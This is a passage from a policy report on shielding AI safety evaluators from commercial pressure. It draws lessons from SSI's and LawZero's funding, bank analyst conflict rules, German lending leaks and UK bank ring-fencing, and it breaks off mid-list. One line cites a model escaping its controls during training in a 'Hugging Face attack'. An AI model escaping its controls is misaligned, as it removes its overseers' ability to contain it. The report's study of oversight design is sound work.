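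Having no products removes some pressure. No customer is waiting for SSI's next model, and a rival's launch can't take sales from it. If its testers want six more months, the delay uses up cash but doesn't break a promise to a customer.

The investors still want a return. Anyone who bought in at $32 billion and hopes to triple the money needs SSI to be worth $96 billion, and venture capital funds usually have to return money to their own backers within about ten years. A company can hardly justify that valuation without earning revenue or being acquired. Meta tried to buy SSI in 2025 and, when that failed, hired Gross.

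The pressure may also be worse when it arrives. A developer that delays one model can keep selling the previous one, but SSI would have nothing else to sell, and almost all of the company's value would depend on a single release. Its staff would also have no experience of how the public uses or misuses their models.

Sutskever has acknowledged part of this problem. In a November 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he said SSI might change its plan, because development could take a long time and people would benefit from seeing powerful AI before it was finished. That's a respectable safety argument for an earlier release, but it also shows that SSI can drop its main protection whenever its chief executive changes his mind. Gioino notes that Sutskever didn't give SSI any guardians like OpenAI's or Anthropic's, so no outside body has to approve such a change.

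Nvidia is an unusual backer because it makes money when AI developers buy chips, so it may not care much whether SSI sells anything soon. But it benefits if SSI trains bigger models, and a lab that depends on Nvidia for scarce chips will find it awkward to ignore Nvidia's wishes.

### LawZero and its donors

Deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio founded LawZero in Montreal in June 2025 as a nonprofit lab, so it has no investors. It started with about $30 million from donors, which Bengio expected to last roughly 18 months.

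LawZero wants to build what Bengio calls a Scientist AI, a system that estimates how likely a statement is to be true and has no goals of its own. A developer could use it to estimate the chance that an AI agent's proposed action would cause harm, and block the action if that chance was too high. Commercial developers have less reason to build such a system because customers mostly want agents that complete tasks.

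Nobody at LawZero gets rich from an early launch, but the laboratory needs its next grant. Most of its first donors were already worried about catastrophic risks from AI. If its researchers found that those risks were smaller than they had feared, they might have trouble raising money, so donors could push research toward alarm just as investors push it toward reassurance. Some donors also have commercial interests, such as Jaan Tallinn, who led Anthropic's first big funding round. There is no sign that he has used his donation to influence LawZero, and a laboratory with several donors can risk annoying one of them. Donors also rarely care whether a result arrives before a rival's launch, which removes the pressure most likely to shorten a test.

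### Money that nobody can take back

An endowment would protect a laboratory from donors who change their minds. The donor permanently gives away a large sum, independent trustees invest it, and the laboratory spends perhaps 5 percent of it a year. LawZero's starting budget works out to about $20 million a year, which would require an endowment of $400 million, or about 0.2 percent of the OpenAI Foundation's wealth. An institute that spent as much as DeepMind, about $1.9 billion a year, would need $38 billion.

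The Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity, is an encouraging precedent. Henry Wellcome left it his drug company when he died in 1936. The trust began selling shares to the public in 1986 and sold its remaining stake to Glaxo, a rival drug company, in 1995. It now has more than £30 billion in varied investments and can fund research that no drug company wants. But by selling, it also gave up its say over how the company tested its drugs. The OpenAI Foundation has the same choice, since it can make its income independent of OpenAI only by selling shares. It could keep the special shares that let it appoint directors, at least on paper, but it would have a smaller financial stake in the company it was supposed to control.

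Endowment trustees who answer to no one can keep funding poor research for decades. An endowment's income also grows slowly, while the cost of training frontier models has risen very fast, so an institute that could afford to train a competitive model in its first year might not be able to five years later.

### Does a laboratory without products have anything worth testing?

OpenAI and Anthropic operate on a far larger scale than SSI and LawZero. OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026, about 40 times what SSI had raised by the spring of 2025 and 4,000 times LawZero's starting budget. Anthropic raised $65 billion two months later, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO in Race With OpenAI* (2026). At $2 an hour for a high-end Nvidia chip, a rough price for 2025, LawZero could have rented about 1,700 chips for a year with its entire starting budget. In October 2025,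 Anthropic arranged to use up to a million of Google's chips.

Sutskever told Patel that the gap in research is smaller than such totals suggest, because big developers use much of their computing power to serve customers and improve products. His point is reasonable for SSI, which can put nearly everything into research. It doesn't apply much to LawZero, since even a small fraction of Anthropic's capacity is far more than LawZero can afford.

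A small laboratory can still do good work on models that other organizations have released for download. Many methods for detecting deception or controlling agents don't require the newest system. But some dangers may appear only in the most capable models, and the laboratory then needs a developer's permission to study those models. The developer can set conditions or withdraw access, so the laboratory is again exposed to commercial pressure through the developer.

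A laboratory that trains its own frontier model avoids this dependence but may face less scrutiny than a company with products. Customers and journalists find faults that testers miss, but they can't examine an unreleased model. California's frontier AI law also applies its strictest requirements, including publishing a safety framework, only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A company with no customers could therefore train a very dangerous model and remain exempt from those requirements for years.

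Keeping a model private protects the public from people who would misuse it, but it doesn't protect anyone if the model escapes its controls during training, as the Hugging Face attack showed. SSI could answer this objection by letting outside evaluators work inside the laboratory, as OpenAI and Anthropic now do. Its investors could have made that a condition of funding, but there's no public sign that they did.

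## Do information barriers keep commercial influence out of research?

A developer can limit what its evaluators hear from the people who sell its models without giving up its products or changing its owner. Investment banks have long used these information barriers, and economists have studied their effect on share analysts closely because analysts publish dated ratings that anyone can compare. Biased ratings fell sharply at the American banks with the strictest rules. But those banks also changed how they paid analysts and who managed them, so the barriers explain only part of the decline.

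### How banking fees influenced analysts

Investment banks earn fees by helping companies sell shares and bonds or buy other companies. Many also employ analysts, who tell investors whether to buy, hold or sell particular shares. A company choosing a bank to sell its shares will usually prefer one whose analyst praises them, so in the late 1990s a favorable rating helped a bank win business and a harsh one could lose it.

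In *Testimony Concerning Global Research Analyst Settlement*, Donaldson (2003), who chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the main American markets regulator, said that many banks based analysts' pay largely on investment banking profits. At some of these banks, bankers also helped evaluate the analysts. He described how Jack Grubman, an analyst at Salomon Smith Barney, published a "buy" rating on a company and told two colleagues by email the same day that it deserved "underperform" and was a "pig". A technology analyst at Credit Suisse First Boston complained of "unwritten rules" that bankers had imposed to keep clients happy. The analyst had learned these rules from earlier incidents, so nobody had to repeat them for each new report.

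Ten large banks settled with the SEC, New York's attorney general and other regulators in April 2003 for more than $1.4 billion, without admitting or denying the charges. Two more banks settled on much the same terms in 2004. All 12 agreed to separate research from investment banking under what became known as the Global Research Analyst Settlement.

### What the settlement separated

Regulators also wrote general rules for the whole industry, which were weaker in some respects. In 2010 a court dropped several of the settlement's terms at the banks' request, mostly where a general rule gave similar protection. GAO's *Securities Research* (2012), a report by the auditors who work for Congress, compares the versions. These were the main terms:

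| Original term | What it cut | After 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Senior managers set the research budget without bankers' input | Money | Kept |
| Research and banking have separate reporting lines | Authority | Dropped; a general rule barred bankers from supervising analysts |
| Bankers have no say in which companies analysts cover | Authority | Kept |
| Analysts' pay doesn't depend on banking revenue or bankers' opinions | Personal incentives | Dropped; a general rule barred pay based on particular deals |
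| Analysts stay away from sales pitches and investor road shows | Personal incentives | Dropped; a general rule said much the same |
| Analysts and bankers work in separate offices | Information | Kept |
| Analysts and bankers discuss deals only under supervision | Information | Kept |

Only the last two are information barriers in the strict sense, and even these allowed some contact. Bankers could ask an analyst about a proposed deal if a lawyer or compliance officer was present, or if the question went through research managers. Analysts could also advise the committee that approved deals, and they had a right to do so without the deal's bankers present.

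The settlement left one incentive in place by allowing an analyst's pay to reflect the whole bank's results, including investment banking fees.

The barriers were also imperfect in practice. GAO reports that one bank's system for blocking electronic messages between the two departments failed for nearly nine months. Investor advocates pointed out that analysts and bankers could talk outside the office. But reports by two of the independent monitors who checked the banks suggest that separate offices still helped by reminding people that they weren't supposed to talk.

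### Did the ratings become less biased?

At one point during the late-1990s boom, analysts issued 35 buy recommendations for every sell. By June 2003 the ratio was 3 to 1. The rules can't explain the whole decline, because it began in mid-2000, two years before the first rule. Share prices were falling then, which gave analysts other reasons to be pessimistic.

A more useful comparison is between analysts whose banks worked for a company and analysts whose banks didn't, since both groups faced the same market. Kadan, Madureira and colleagues (2009) made this comparison in *Conflicts of Interest and Stock Recommendations* for two periods, November 2000 to August 2002 and September 2002 to December 2004. In the first period, analysts were more likely to recommend a share if their own bank had recently helped to sell it. That bias largely disappeared in the second. But in an earlier draft with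 the same title, Wang and Kadan report that these analysts were still especially reluctant to issue pessimistic ratings. An AI evaluator with the same reluctance might stop calling doubtful models safe but still avoid calling any of them dangerous.

The later period mixes the effects of the general rules and the settlement. Shane Corwin, Stephannie Larocque and Michael Stegemoller separated them by comparing the 12 settlement banks with banks that had to follow only the general rules. They used ratings from 1998 to 2009 and measured how far each rating was from the median of all analysts covering the same share (Larocque, 2017, *Investment Banking Relationships and Analyst Affiliation Bias*). They checked whether analysts were more generous to companies for which their bank had sold shares or bonds or advised on a merger.

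Before the settlement, analysts at both groups of banks were more generous to clients. Afterward, the bias fell by as much as 81 percent at the settlement banks and was gone by the end of the period, but it remained strong at the other banks.

This is good evidence that separation can work inside a company that keeps both businesses. It is weaker evidence for the information barrier in particular, because the settlement banks had stricter rules but had also paid large penalties and knew regulators were watching them. Larocque and her colleagues think the higher expected cost of publishing biased research explains the result.

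They also found that the bias that remained at the settlement banks came from analysts who had worked there before 2003, while newly hired analysts showed none. Both groups worked behind the same barrier, so if blocking information had been the main remedy, it should have worked for both. The earlier hires may have had friends among the bankers, or old ratings they didn't want to reverse.

Analysts also knew who the clients were, because share sales are public and the general rules required research reports to disclose when the company they covered was a client. The bias fell even though analysts still had the information that created the conflict, so changes to pay, management and the risk of punishment probably did more than the barrier to reduce it.

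A comparison with other countries gives some evidence that the American reforms mattered. Wu, Wilson and Wu (2017), in *Was the Global Settlement Effective in Mitigating Systematic Bias*, found that optimism among analysts with banking ties fell more in the United States than elsewhere over 180 days, though the results over 90 days were mixed.

Separating research from banking also had drawbacks. A working paper described in Hedge Fund Alpha's *The Global Settlement, All-Star Analyst Departures And Their Impact* found that star analysts left after their pay no longer depended on banking, and that their banks lost some of their business selling shares. One study GAO reviewed found that investment bank analysts' earnings forecasts became less accurate compared with those of other analysts. An AI developer that didn't let its evaluators share in the rewards of a successful launch might also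 lose some of its best ones to product teams or rivals.

### Leaks between lending and trading

Leaks through a barrier are hard to study because people seldom record them. Haselmann, Leuz and Schreiber (2026), in *Know Your Customer*, looked for the effects of leaks on German banks' share trading. Companies that need a loan often tell their banks about a coming merger or a bad quarter. EU law forbids the bank to trade on such news. It may still trade the company's shares, as long as it has an effective barrier between the people who know and the people who trade.

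Haselmann and colleagues combined the central bank's loan records with regulators' data on about 168 million trades, covering 39,994 corporate announcements between 2012 and 2017. They counted a bank as close to a company if it was the largest lender or provided at least a quarter of the company's loans. They compared different banks' trades around the same announcement. They also compared each bank's trades in its borrowers with its trades in other companies in the same industry.

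A bank trading at random would trade in the right direction both before and after an announcement 25 percent of the time. Banks overall did so 25.7 percent of the time, hardly better than chance. But a close lender's probability of getting both trades right was 6.2 percentage points higher around unscheduled news that moved the share price by more than 2 percent. The extra profit was about €400,000 per borrower each quarter, or roughly €4.4 million for a bank with the average of 11 such borrowers.

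Banks didn't trade successfully in companies just before they began lending to them or just after they stopped, as they should have if they simply understood their borrowers well. They also weren't generally good at trading in companies they didn't lend to. They did better with those companies only when an announcement, such as a joint venture, also involved one of their borrowers.

Haselmann and colleagues could see trades but not conversations, so they can't say exactly how the information traveled. Some of it may have been gossip. Some may also have come through the bank's risk managers, who have to see both lending and trading to limit the bank's total losses. If they suddenly order traders to reduce a bet against a borrower, the traders can guess that good news is coming without anyone telling them. Banks were in fact more likely to abandon bets that forthcoming news would have hurt.

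Some traders probably knew they were breaking the rules. Close lenders built profitable positions through many small trades, and the pattern disappeared for announcements that moved prices by more than 10 percent, which regulators were most likely to investigate. But a 2012 study by Griffin and colleagues found little sign of such trading when investment banks advised on mergers, although it examined market making and trading by the banks' clients. German companies tend to have unusually close ties to their main banks, so leaks may be less common elsewhere.

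AI developers also have people in the risk managers' position. The chief executive knows both the test results and the launch plan, and so does whoever divides computing power between research and customers. If that person tells the testing team that its chips will go to customers from the 14th, the team can estimate the launch date.

### How the settlement ended

The banks asked the court in June and December 2025 to end the remaining terms. The SEC (2025) consented on December 5, and the court later approved the change.

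The best argument for ending the settlement is that newer rules impose most of the same restrictions and apply to every firm. One is *2241. Research Analysts and Research Reports*, a 2015 rule from the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the industry body that oversees American brokers under the SEC's supervision. It bars bankers from supervising analysts, influencing their pay, setting their budget or reviewing their reports before publication, and it bars analysts from taking part in sales pitches. It also requires firms to have information barriers or other safeguards against pressure. Unlike the settlement, it bans anyone at a firm from retaliating against an analyst for an unfavorable report.

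In *Time to Move On*, Robert Cook notes that the rule applies to more than 250 firms besides the surviving settlement banks. Cook runs FINRA, so he was defending his own rule, but he is right that 12 banks shouldn't need separate rules forever if the general ones are good enough. The settlement was written with the expectation that later rules would replace its terms.

The restrictions on conversation had also become awkward. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray, the banks told the court that bankers couldn't ask an analyst for the dial-in details of a public call, or tell one that a client wanted an introduction. In *Statement On The Global Research Analyst Settlement*, SEC commissioner Mark Uyeda (2025) said it was no coincidence that Wall Street had produced much less research since 2004, especially on smaller companies. This argument is weak because many other things changed in those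 years. Uyeda himself mentions European rules that affected American brokers, and Cook attributes the decline to a variety of factors.

Arthur Levitt, a former SEC chairman, objected in the Wall Street Journal that ending the settlement would remove the requirement for supervised conversations. In 2010, the judge had rejected the banks' request to let bankers and analysts discuss market trends without a chaperone, saying that this would undermine the separation.

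Levitt's example was an analyst at a bank outside the settlement who had improperly sought work on a planned share sale. Cook replied that analysts at several settlement banks had done the same for the same sale. His reply is less damaging than it sounds, because the court had dropped the settlement's own ban on sales pitches in 2010, so analysts in both groups were breaking a rule that applied to the whole industry.

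Corwin, Larocque and Stegemoller also give some reason to worry, since they found the general rules of the time largely ineffective. FINRA's 2015 rule is stricter, notably on budgets, so it may work better. But Cook's evidence that it does is mainly enforcement cases, which show only that FINRA catches some offenders.

The settlement lasted much longer than OpenAI's computing pledge or Google's safety board for DeepMind. The banks' directors couldn't end it on their own, because they needed a judge's approval and, in practice, the SEC's support.

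### What should evaluators know?

An AI developer shouldn't copy the banks' barrier exactly. Share analysts can do much of their work from published accounts, but safety evaluators depend on their own company for almost everything they test. The barrier should therefore restrict certain subjects and leave most contact alone. A developer could reasonably keep the following from evaluators:

- launch dates, including provisional ones, and any events or advertising booked around them
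- sales forecasts and estimates of what a delay would cost
- rivals' release schedules
- product managers' opinions about which test result would be convenient

Evaluators can't do their job properly without some other information, which the company should have to provide:

- the model itself, including versions without the usual refusals, and enough computing power to test it
- details of its training, such as what behavior the developer rewarded and what has changed since the last version
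- reports of accidents and strange behavior during training, internal use and earlier releases
- the tools, permissions and kinds of users the model will have

Plans to let a model send emails and run programs are partly commercial, but researchers need to know about them because such a model needs different tests from one that only answers questions. Product managers can describe these plans without giving a date or a revenue target. Google's responsibility staff worried about losing this kind of knowledge when managers moved them out of DeepMind.

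Information about rivals' releases is harder to classify. If a competitor has already released a model with the same dangerous ability, releasing another may add less risk. That should affect the decision to release the model but not the measurement of what it can do, so the people deciding can consider it after the evaluators have finished.

Some evidence from fingerprint analysis suggests that irrelevant information can distort expert judgment. In 2006, Itiel Dror and two colleagues gave each of five fingerprint examiners a pair of prints that the examiner had declared a match years before. The researchers told them, falsely, that the prints came from a notorious case of mistaken identity. Four of the five changed their answers. The sample was tiny, and the false story strongly suggested that the prints didn't match, but many results in AI safety testing are at least as open to interpretation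 as a fingerprint.

### Can evaluators guess the launch date?

Evaluators can often work out a launch date that an information barrier is meant to hide. An early invitation to a launch party, like the one for GPT-4o, reveals the date, and most people in an office notice when the marketing department gets busy. Rivals' launches are public, so evaluators also know when their own company is under pressure to respond.

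A barrier can be useful even if evaluators correctly guess the launch date, because a rule against discussing the date also limits what managers can say. A product manager who is barred from mentioning it can't easily tell an evaluator that her doubts will cost the company $50 million, and if he does, she can report a clear violation. An evaluator who has only guessed the date is also harder to blame for missing it.

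The barrier does much less to stop commercial pressure from shortening the test. Evaluators who get one week know their deadline even if nobody tells them the reason for it. Secrecy could make things worse if it keeps them from planning their work or objecting that the launch date leaves too little time. A developer that wants to hide the launch date should therefore set the testing period on technical grounds, perhaps six weeks for a new model and two for a minor update, and tell everyone when it ends. The product side can then plan its launch around the tests. If it wants to launch a new model after three weeks, the evaluators should be able to ask for the remaining three without hearing the sales forecast, but someone else still has to decide whether to grant the request.

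A barrier also doesn't remove the incentive created by any shares that evaluators own in the company. The settlement partly addressed personal incentives at the banks by tying analysts' pay in large part to the accuracy of their research. This approach is hard to copy in AI safety because a missed danger might not appear for years, if ever.

### Getting findings to the people who need them

Information barriers are dangerous if they block information in both directions. A model's builders need to know about a fault to fix it, and security staff may need to know within minutes. It isn't publicly known whether OpenAI's safety committee heard the warnings that came before the Hugging Face attack. A rule that made test results more confidential would make such warnings easier to miss.

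Urgent findings should go immediately to everyone who can stop a test, a training run or a release. Ordinary findings need a little more protection while evaluators write them up. The general rules for banks once let bankers check the facts in a draft research report. In 2005, regulators' staff recommended ending this because they thought it raised doubts about the analysts' objectivity. For the same reason, product managers should have to wait for the final version of a safety report, although engineers could check the facts in a draft.

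Developers should also copy the banks' approval committees by letting an evaluator speak to the people deciding on a release without the product manager in the room. The settlement also required a bank that stopped covering a company to publish a final report explaining why, unless the earlier coverage had been purely technical. A developer that abandons a safety test should at least have to give its safety committee the results so far and a reason for stopping.

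These rules would give companies new ways to punish evaluators, who could be dismissed for breaking any limit on sharing information. OpenAI gave this kind of reason when it dismissed three safety employees. FINRA's ban on retaliation is a sensible model, but a similar ban at AI companies would need someone outside the company to enforce it. It should also explicitly allow evaluators to discuss their findings with the company's appointed auditors.

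A developer could measure whether its evaluators are biased, much as Corwin, Larocque and Stegemoller did with analysts. Its own team and its embedded outside evaluators would test the same models and record their conclusions before comparing them. Consistently milder findings from the in-house team would be a warning sign. Both teams would need the same access and time, and the comparison would have to cover many models, because two good evaluators can honestly disagree about a single model.

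## What does UK bank ring-fencing show about separation required by law?

Information barriers divide people who still work for the same company. UK law goes further by requiring the country's largest banks to put ordinary retail banking in a separate company, whose independence a regulator enforces. The rules have applied in full since 2019, and a bank's board cannot cancel them. But they protect depositors from losses and do little to stop an owner from influencing people's judgment, so an AI law could copy the enforcement more easily than the rules themselves.

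### Which banks have to separate what

After the financial crisis of 2008–09, the UK Treasury set up the Independent Commission on Banking, chaired by the economist John Vickers. In September 2011 the commission recommended ring-fencing, so that an investment bank's collapse wouldn't stop households and small businesses from withdrawing money, making payments or using an overdraft. Parliament made ring-fencing law in the Financial Services (Banking Reform) Act 2013, and it took full effect on January 1, 2019.

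A bank now has to ring-fence if it does a significant amount of trading and holds more than £35 billion in core deposits, which come from individuals and small businesses. Five groups qualify: Barclays, HSBC, Lloyds, NatWest and Santander. Each keeps its retail deposits in a ring-fenced bank and its investment banking elsewhere.

The ring-fenced bank may not trade in commodities or in investments on its own account, with exceptions such as managing its own risks and selling simple derivatives to customers. It also may not lend to most other financial institutions, because their losses could reach depositors indirectly. When the rules took effect, it also could not open a branch or subsidiary outside the European Economic Area.

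Banks can put many activities, including mortgages and loans to large companies, on either side of the ring-fence. Barclays put relatively little inside and kept a larger bank outside for its international business, while Lloyds and NatWest put most of their business inside.

### How independent is a ring-fenced bank?

The same parent usually owns the companies on both sides, so the law and the regulator's rules limit what the group can do to the ring-fenced bank:

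- At least half of its directors, not counting the chair, must be independent people who don't work for the bank.
- It must hold its own capital, to absorb losses, and its own liquid assets, to pay depositors who want their money back.
- It must deal with the rest of the group at arm's length, on the terms it would accept from a stranger.
- It can lend to its sister companies on those terms, but it has to hold capital against the risk. It can't lend to the investment banking side of another ring-fenced group at all.
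- It can get regular services from its group, such as computing and property management, only from another company inside the fence or from a company that does nothing but provide services.
- Its contracts for essential services must not let a supplier cut it off because another company in the group is in trouble.

The Ring-fencing and Proprietary Trading Independent Review (2022), known as the Skeoch review after its chair, Keith Skeoch, concluded that directors of a ring-fenced bank can refuse an order to break the ring-fencing rules, just as they can refuse an order to cheat customers. Some banks had complained that ring-fencing put these directors in an impossible position, because a wholly owned subsidiary's directors normally have to serve the parent's interests. The review disagreed because breaking the law is hardly ever in a company's interest.

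However, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, expects a ring-fenced bank to follow its parent's instructions unless they could lead to a breach of those rules. The bank is therefore independent only on matters that a specific rule covers. The PRA can also waive or modify its governance rules for a particular bank if they are "unduly burdensome", and it has done so several times.

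Most of these governance rules copy ordinary guidance on how to run a company. The Skeoch review still supported writing them into the rulebook, because the PRA can't punish a bank for ignoring guidance.

### Resilience and rigidity

The Skeoch review concluded that ring-fencing had made retail banking safer by requiring large, complex groups to put deposit-taking in separate banks, which were easier to supervise. By then, the main capital ratios at ring-fenced groups were more than three times their 2007 level. Ring-fencing accounts for only part of that increase, since international rules had required banks everywhere to hold more capital.

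The review found no evidence that banks were "tunnelling under" the fence. The finding is encouraging, but it rests partly on anecdotal evidence of caution, and the regime was only about three years old at the time. *Ring-fencing in financial networks* (Bardoscia and Pang, 2023) models how losses spread between banks and finds that ring-fenced banks are insulated from those losses, largely because they can't lend to other financial institutions. No ring-fenced group has failed since 2019, so nobody has seen whether the fence would work in a real collapse.

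Ring-fencing did less for its other main aim, sparing taxpayers from having to rescue a big bank. Lawmakers had assumed that the investment bank could go bankrupt while the retail bank carried on. The Bank of England told Skeoch's panel that it couldn't let a big investment bank go into insolvency, because the economy also depends on services outside the fence. It would instead use the resolution regime, a set of legal powers to impose losses on a failing bank's investors and keep the whole group running. Lawmakers had drawn the boundary around the services they considered critical in 2011, and regulators later changed their minds about which services were critical.

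The rules were also rigid. The ban on lending to financial institutions applied to local mortgage brokers and financial advisers, whom lawmakers hadn't meant to include. One small business told the panel that it couldn't get even a basic savings account because the law classed it as a financial institution. Some banks withdrew services that the law allowed, because checking whether each customer qualified cost too much.

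### Cheaper mortgages, riskier small banks

Before ring-fencing, a banking group could use retail deposits to fund almost any part of its business. Afterward, those deposits could fund only the ring-fenced part of the group. Chavaz and Elliott's *Separating deposit-taking from investment banking* estimated that the share of funding from retail deposits rose by about 18 percentage points for assets allowed inside the ring-fence, such as mortgages, and fell by about 45 points for assets outside it. Between 2010 and 2019, retail deposits cost about 0.7 percentage points less than money from financial markets, a saving of about £7 million a year for every £1 billion of funding.

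*Side effects of separating retail and investment banking* (Chavaz and Elliott, 2026) examines what the banks did with this money by comparing banks that had to restructure a lot with banks that had to change little. It also compares loans with different start dates and lengths, since the reform affected some more than others. The affected banks shifted toward mortgages, which made borrowing cheaper for households, and cut back on large loans shared with other banks. An earlier version (Chavaz and Elliott, 2020) reports that the big banks didn't lower their mortgage standards. But smaller banks lost market share and moved into riskier mortgages, so a reform meant to make banking safer increased risk at these banks.

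The Skeoch review panel thought these effects were small. It found that ring-fenced banks' share of the mortgage market barely moved in the three years to mid-2020, from 69.1 percent to 69.0 percent. Chavaz and Elliott's method is better at detecting an effect, because a steady total can hide two changes that cancel out. The panel may still be right that the effects were small, because research it cites attributes about 10 percent of the fall in mortgage lenders' margins between 2013 and 2019 to ring-fencing.

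### What compliance cost

Banks told Skeoch's panel that they had spent about £2.9 billion setting up the new structures, near the top of the Treasury's forecast of £0.5 billion to £3 billion. They put the ongoing cost at £1.5 billion a year, below the forecast of £1.8 billion to £3.9 billion. About £500 million of that was for operations, and the rest was mostly lost business and less efficient use of capital.

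These are the banks' own estimates, and banks that disliked the rules had no reason to underestimate the cost. Even so, the operating cost is modest, at about £570 million a year in today's prices, or 2.3 percent of the £24.7 billion that the ring-fenced banks spent on administration in 2025.

### How the fence has moved

The government can change the ring-fencing rules quickly in an emergency. In March 2023 HSBC's ring-fenced bank bought the failing British arm of Silicon Valley Bank, and within days the Treasury used emergency powers to change the ring-fencing law for the deal. Few people objected, since the alternative was a bank failure, but the episode shows that separation required by law can also be overridden.

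Ordinary changes to the ring-fencing rules have taken years. The Skeoch review recommended a looser regime in March 2022, and the first big package of changes took effect in February 2025. It raised the deposit threshold from £25 billion to £35 billion and exempted banks that do little trading. It also let ring-fenced banks sell more kinds of derivatives and invest a limited amount in small companies.

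As chancellor, Rachel Reeves promised in July 2025 to keep ring-fencing but reform it to support economic growth. HM Treasury published the resulting review, *Safeguarding Stability, Enabling Growth*, in May 2026. Its main proposal is a "New Growth Allowance" that would let ring-fenced banks do some business that the law now forbids, up to 10 percent of their credit-risk-weighted assets, a measure that counts risky loans more heavily than safe ones. The Treasury thinks this could provide up to £80 billion of financing for companies and infrastructure.

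HM Treasury's July consultation, also titled *Safeguarding Stability, Enabling Growth* (2026), explains how the limit would work. The new business would count toward the total on which the bank calculates its 10 percent, so a bank with £90 billion of ordinary risk-weighted loans could add £10 billion, or about 11 percent of those loans. The bank would also average its figures over three years, because the Treasury reasonably doesn't want the limit to jump whenever a bank's loans change. Read literally, that would let a bank that had not used the allowance for two years use about three times the normal amount in the third, unless other limits on risk stopped it. Banks would have to disclose how they used the allowance.

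The Treasury also wants Parliament to move the detailed rules on forbidden activities from legislation into the PRA's rulebook, where the PRA could change them faster. The PRA would no longer have to make a ring-fencing rule if other banking rules already achieved the same purpose. The Treasury would review the deposit threshold every three years, starting in 2028, "with a view to uprating it".

On the same day in July, the PRA proposed deleting its rules on shared services. The law firm Linklaters says in *PRA Proposes Deletion of Shared Services Rules* that this could be the most operationally significant change to ring-fencing since 2019.

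The changes announced in 2026 aren't in force yet. Both consultations have closed, and the Treasury and the PRA expect to finish their rules in 2027. In late November, the bill that would change the underlying law had passed the House of Lords and was in committee in the House of Commons (UK Parliament, *Financial Services and Markets Bill*, 2026).

### Redundant rules or erosion?

The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) has a good argument for deleting the rules on shared services. Its *CP10/26* (2026) describes how they stop junior lawyers from working on both sides of the ring-fence and groups from sharing property managers. Newer rules, which apply to banks generally, protect essential services in other ways. A bank has to identify the services it can't do without and sign contracts that continue if part of the group fails. A group company that provides such services must have enough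 cash or similar assets to cover two months of its overheads. One of the rules the PRA wants to delete is almost the same as one of these newer rules.

Still, the newer rules let a ring-fenced bank depend on its sister companies if the arrangements are properly documented. They also cover only critical services, whereas the old rule covered all regular ones. The argument therefore relies on plans for handling a failing bank, which no large UK bank has had to use. Switzerland had similar plans for Credit Suisse, but when the bank got into trouble in 2023, the authorities arranged a sale to UBS instead.

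The expected savings are small. The Prudential Regulation Authority's (PRA's) *Appendices to CP10/26* (2026) estimates that banks would save between £28 million and £170 million a year, or 0.1 to 0.7 percent of the ring-fenced banks' administrative costs, and that the lower end is more likely. At that end, the five groups would save an average of less than £6 million each a year. The PRA based the estimate on old Treasury figures because the banks had not provided any numbers, although they had complained about the cost.

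The increase in the deposit threshold mostly offset inflation rather than eroding ring-fencing. The threshold rose by 40 percent, as did prices between 2013 and 2025 by the measure the PRA uses in its cost estimate, so in real terms it is about where Parliament first set it.

The growth allowance is a clearer case of erosion, because the Treasury doesn't claim that other rules have made the restriction unnecessary. It wants growing companies to be able to stay with one bank and borrow more cheaply. That aim is legitimate but commercial, and banks had been asking for looser rules. Norman (2026), in *Reeves to make next steps on ring-fencing at Mansion House*, reported that banks were still calling for an overhaul in July.

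The government did reject the most damaging request, which came from some banks that wanted to pass money from inside the ring-fence to their investment banks without holding capital against the risk. According to the Treasury's May review, this would make the two sides depend on each other financially, which ring-fencing exists to prevent. Other banks had also warned that it could weaken depositors' confidence. Pressure for growth has therefore weakened less central parts of the ring-fence, but the main financial separation has survived.

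Moving detail into the PRA's rulebook may matter most in the long run. It deals with the rigidity that Skeoch's panel criticized, but fewer future changes will need a vote in Parliament. In June 2026 a House of Lords committee warned that the bill could make regulators' accountability to Parliament redundant, according to Professional Adviser's *Lords warns financial services bill could weaken regulators' accountability* (2026). The committee was worried about financial regulation in general, but ring-fencing would be affected too. The Treasury says Parliament will have to approve each transfer of power.

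Even if these changes weaken the ring-fence, they have been slow and public. Banks, journalists and members of Parliament can read the proposals and object before they take effect. OpenAI failed to keep its pledge of computing power to its Superalignment team without any such process.

### Why the comparison with AI is imperfect

Ring-fencing protects depositors from losses elsewhere in the banking group, whereas safety evaluators need protection from the AI developer's influence. If a developer's testers worked for a separate company under the same rules as a ring-fenced bank, that company would have its own capital and independent directors. But if the parent told it to finish testing by Thursday, the regulator would expect it to comply unless a rule set a minimum testing time.

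A ring-fenced bank also makes money, and its staff have sales targets. Nothing in the regime reduces this revenue pressure. If anything, cheap deposits encouraged the big banks to sell more mortgages.

Those deposits also let a retail bank fund itself, and ring-fencing mainly stops money from leaving it. An evaluation company would instead need money to come in, and like DeepMind it would have no outside income unless someone arranged it. A separated business that can't support itself may be closed, as happened in France. The law there required banks with large trading operations to move those operations into separate subsidiaries. The Skeoch review reports that the banks later closed all of these subsidiaries because they performed poorly without the main bank's scale and credit.

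Lawmakers would also have trouble defining what belongs inside the fence. A regulator can count deposits every quarter and average them over three years, but there is no similar way to measure how much of an engineer's work is about safety, since much safety work also improves the product. A narrow definition would let a developer keep safety work outside the fence by relabeling it as product work, while a broad one might move half of the engineers inside.

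The UK had trouble even with a fairly simple category like "financial institution", and cautious banks then turned away customers they could have served. Overcaution would be worse at an AI developer, where an engineer unsure whether the law let her talk to the evaluators might not tell them about a model's strange behavior.

The events that require a test would be easier to define. The law could list the start of a training run above a certain amount of computing power, the first internal use of the resulting model, and its release. Companies can sometimes avoid such triggers. German banks must separate their riskiest trading if their trading assets exceed a limit, but by 2022 none had needed to, because they had all stayed below the limit or given up that trading. A frontier developer would find this harder, since it generally needs enormous computing power to stay at the frontier. Regulators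 would still have to lower the computing threshold as training became more efficient.

A national law separating AI research from revenue pressure would also have a shorter reach than ring-fencing. The UK could ring-fence banks mostly on its own because it was protecting deposits in British banks. With AI, it could ban a foreign developer from selling an untested model to British customers, but it couldn't stop that developer from training the model or using it internally in another country.

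### A ring-fenced company for safety evaluation

Three parts of the regime would transfer well to frontier AI. The first is a law that binds every large company at once, so none loses business to a domestic rival by obeying it. The second is a supervisor that can demand information, punish breaches and ultimately withdraw a company's permission to operate. The PRA supervises only five ring-fenced groups, and the United States has about five to ten frontier developers, so a supervisor could know each of them well. The third is a set of board rules, as long as they are enforceable.

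The evaluation company would test models and report on them, and the developer could still own it. It would need stronger rules than a ring-fenced bank on several points:

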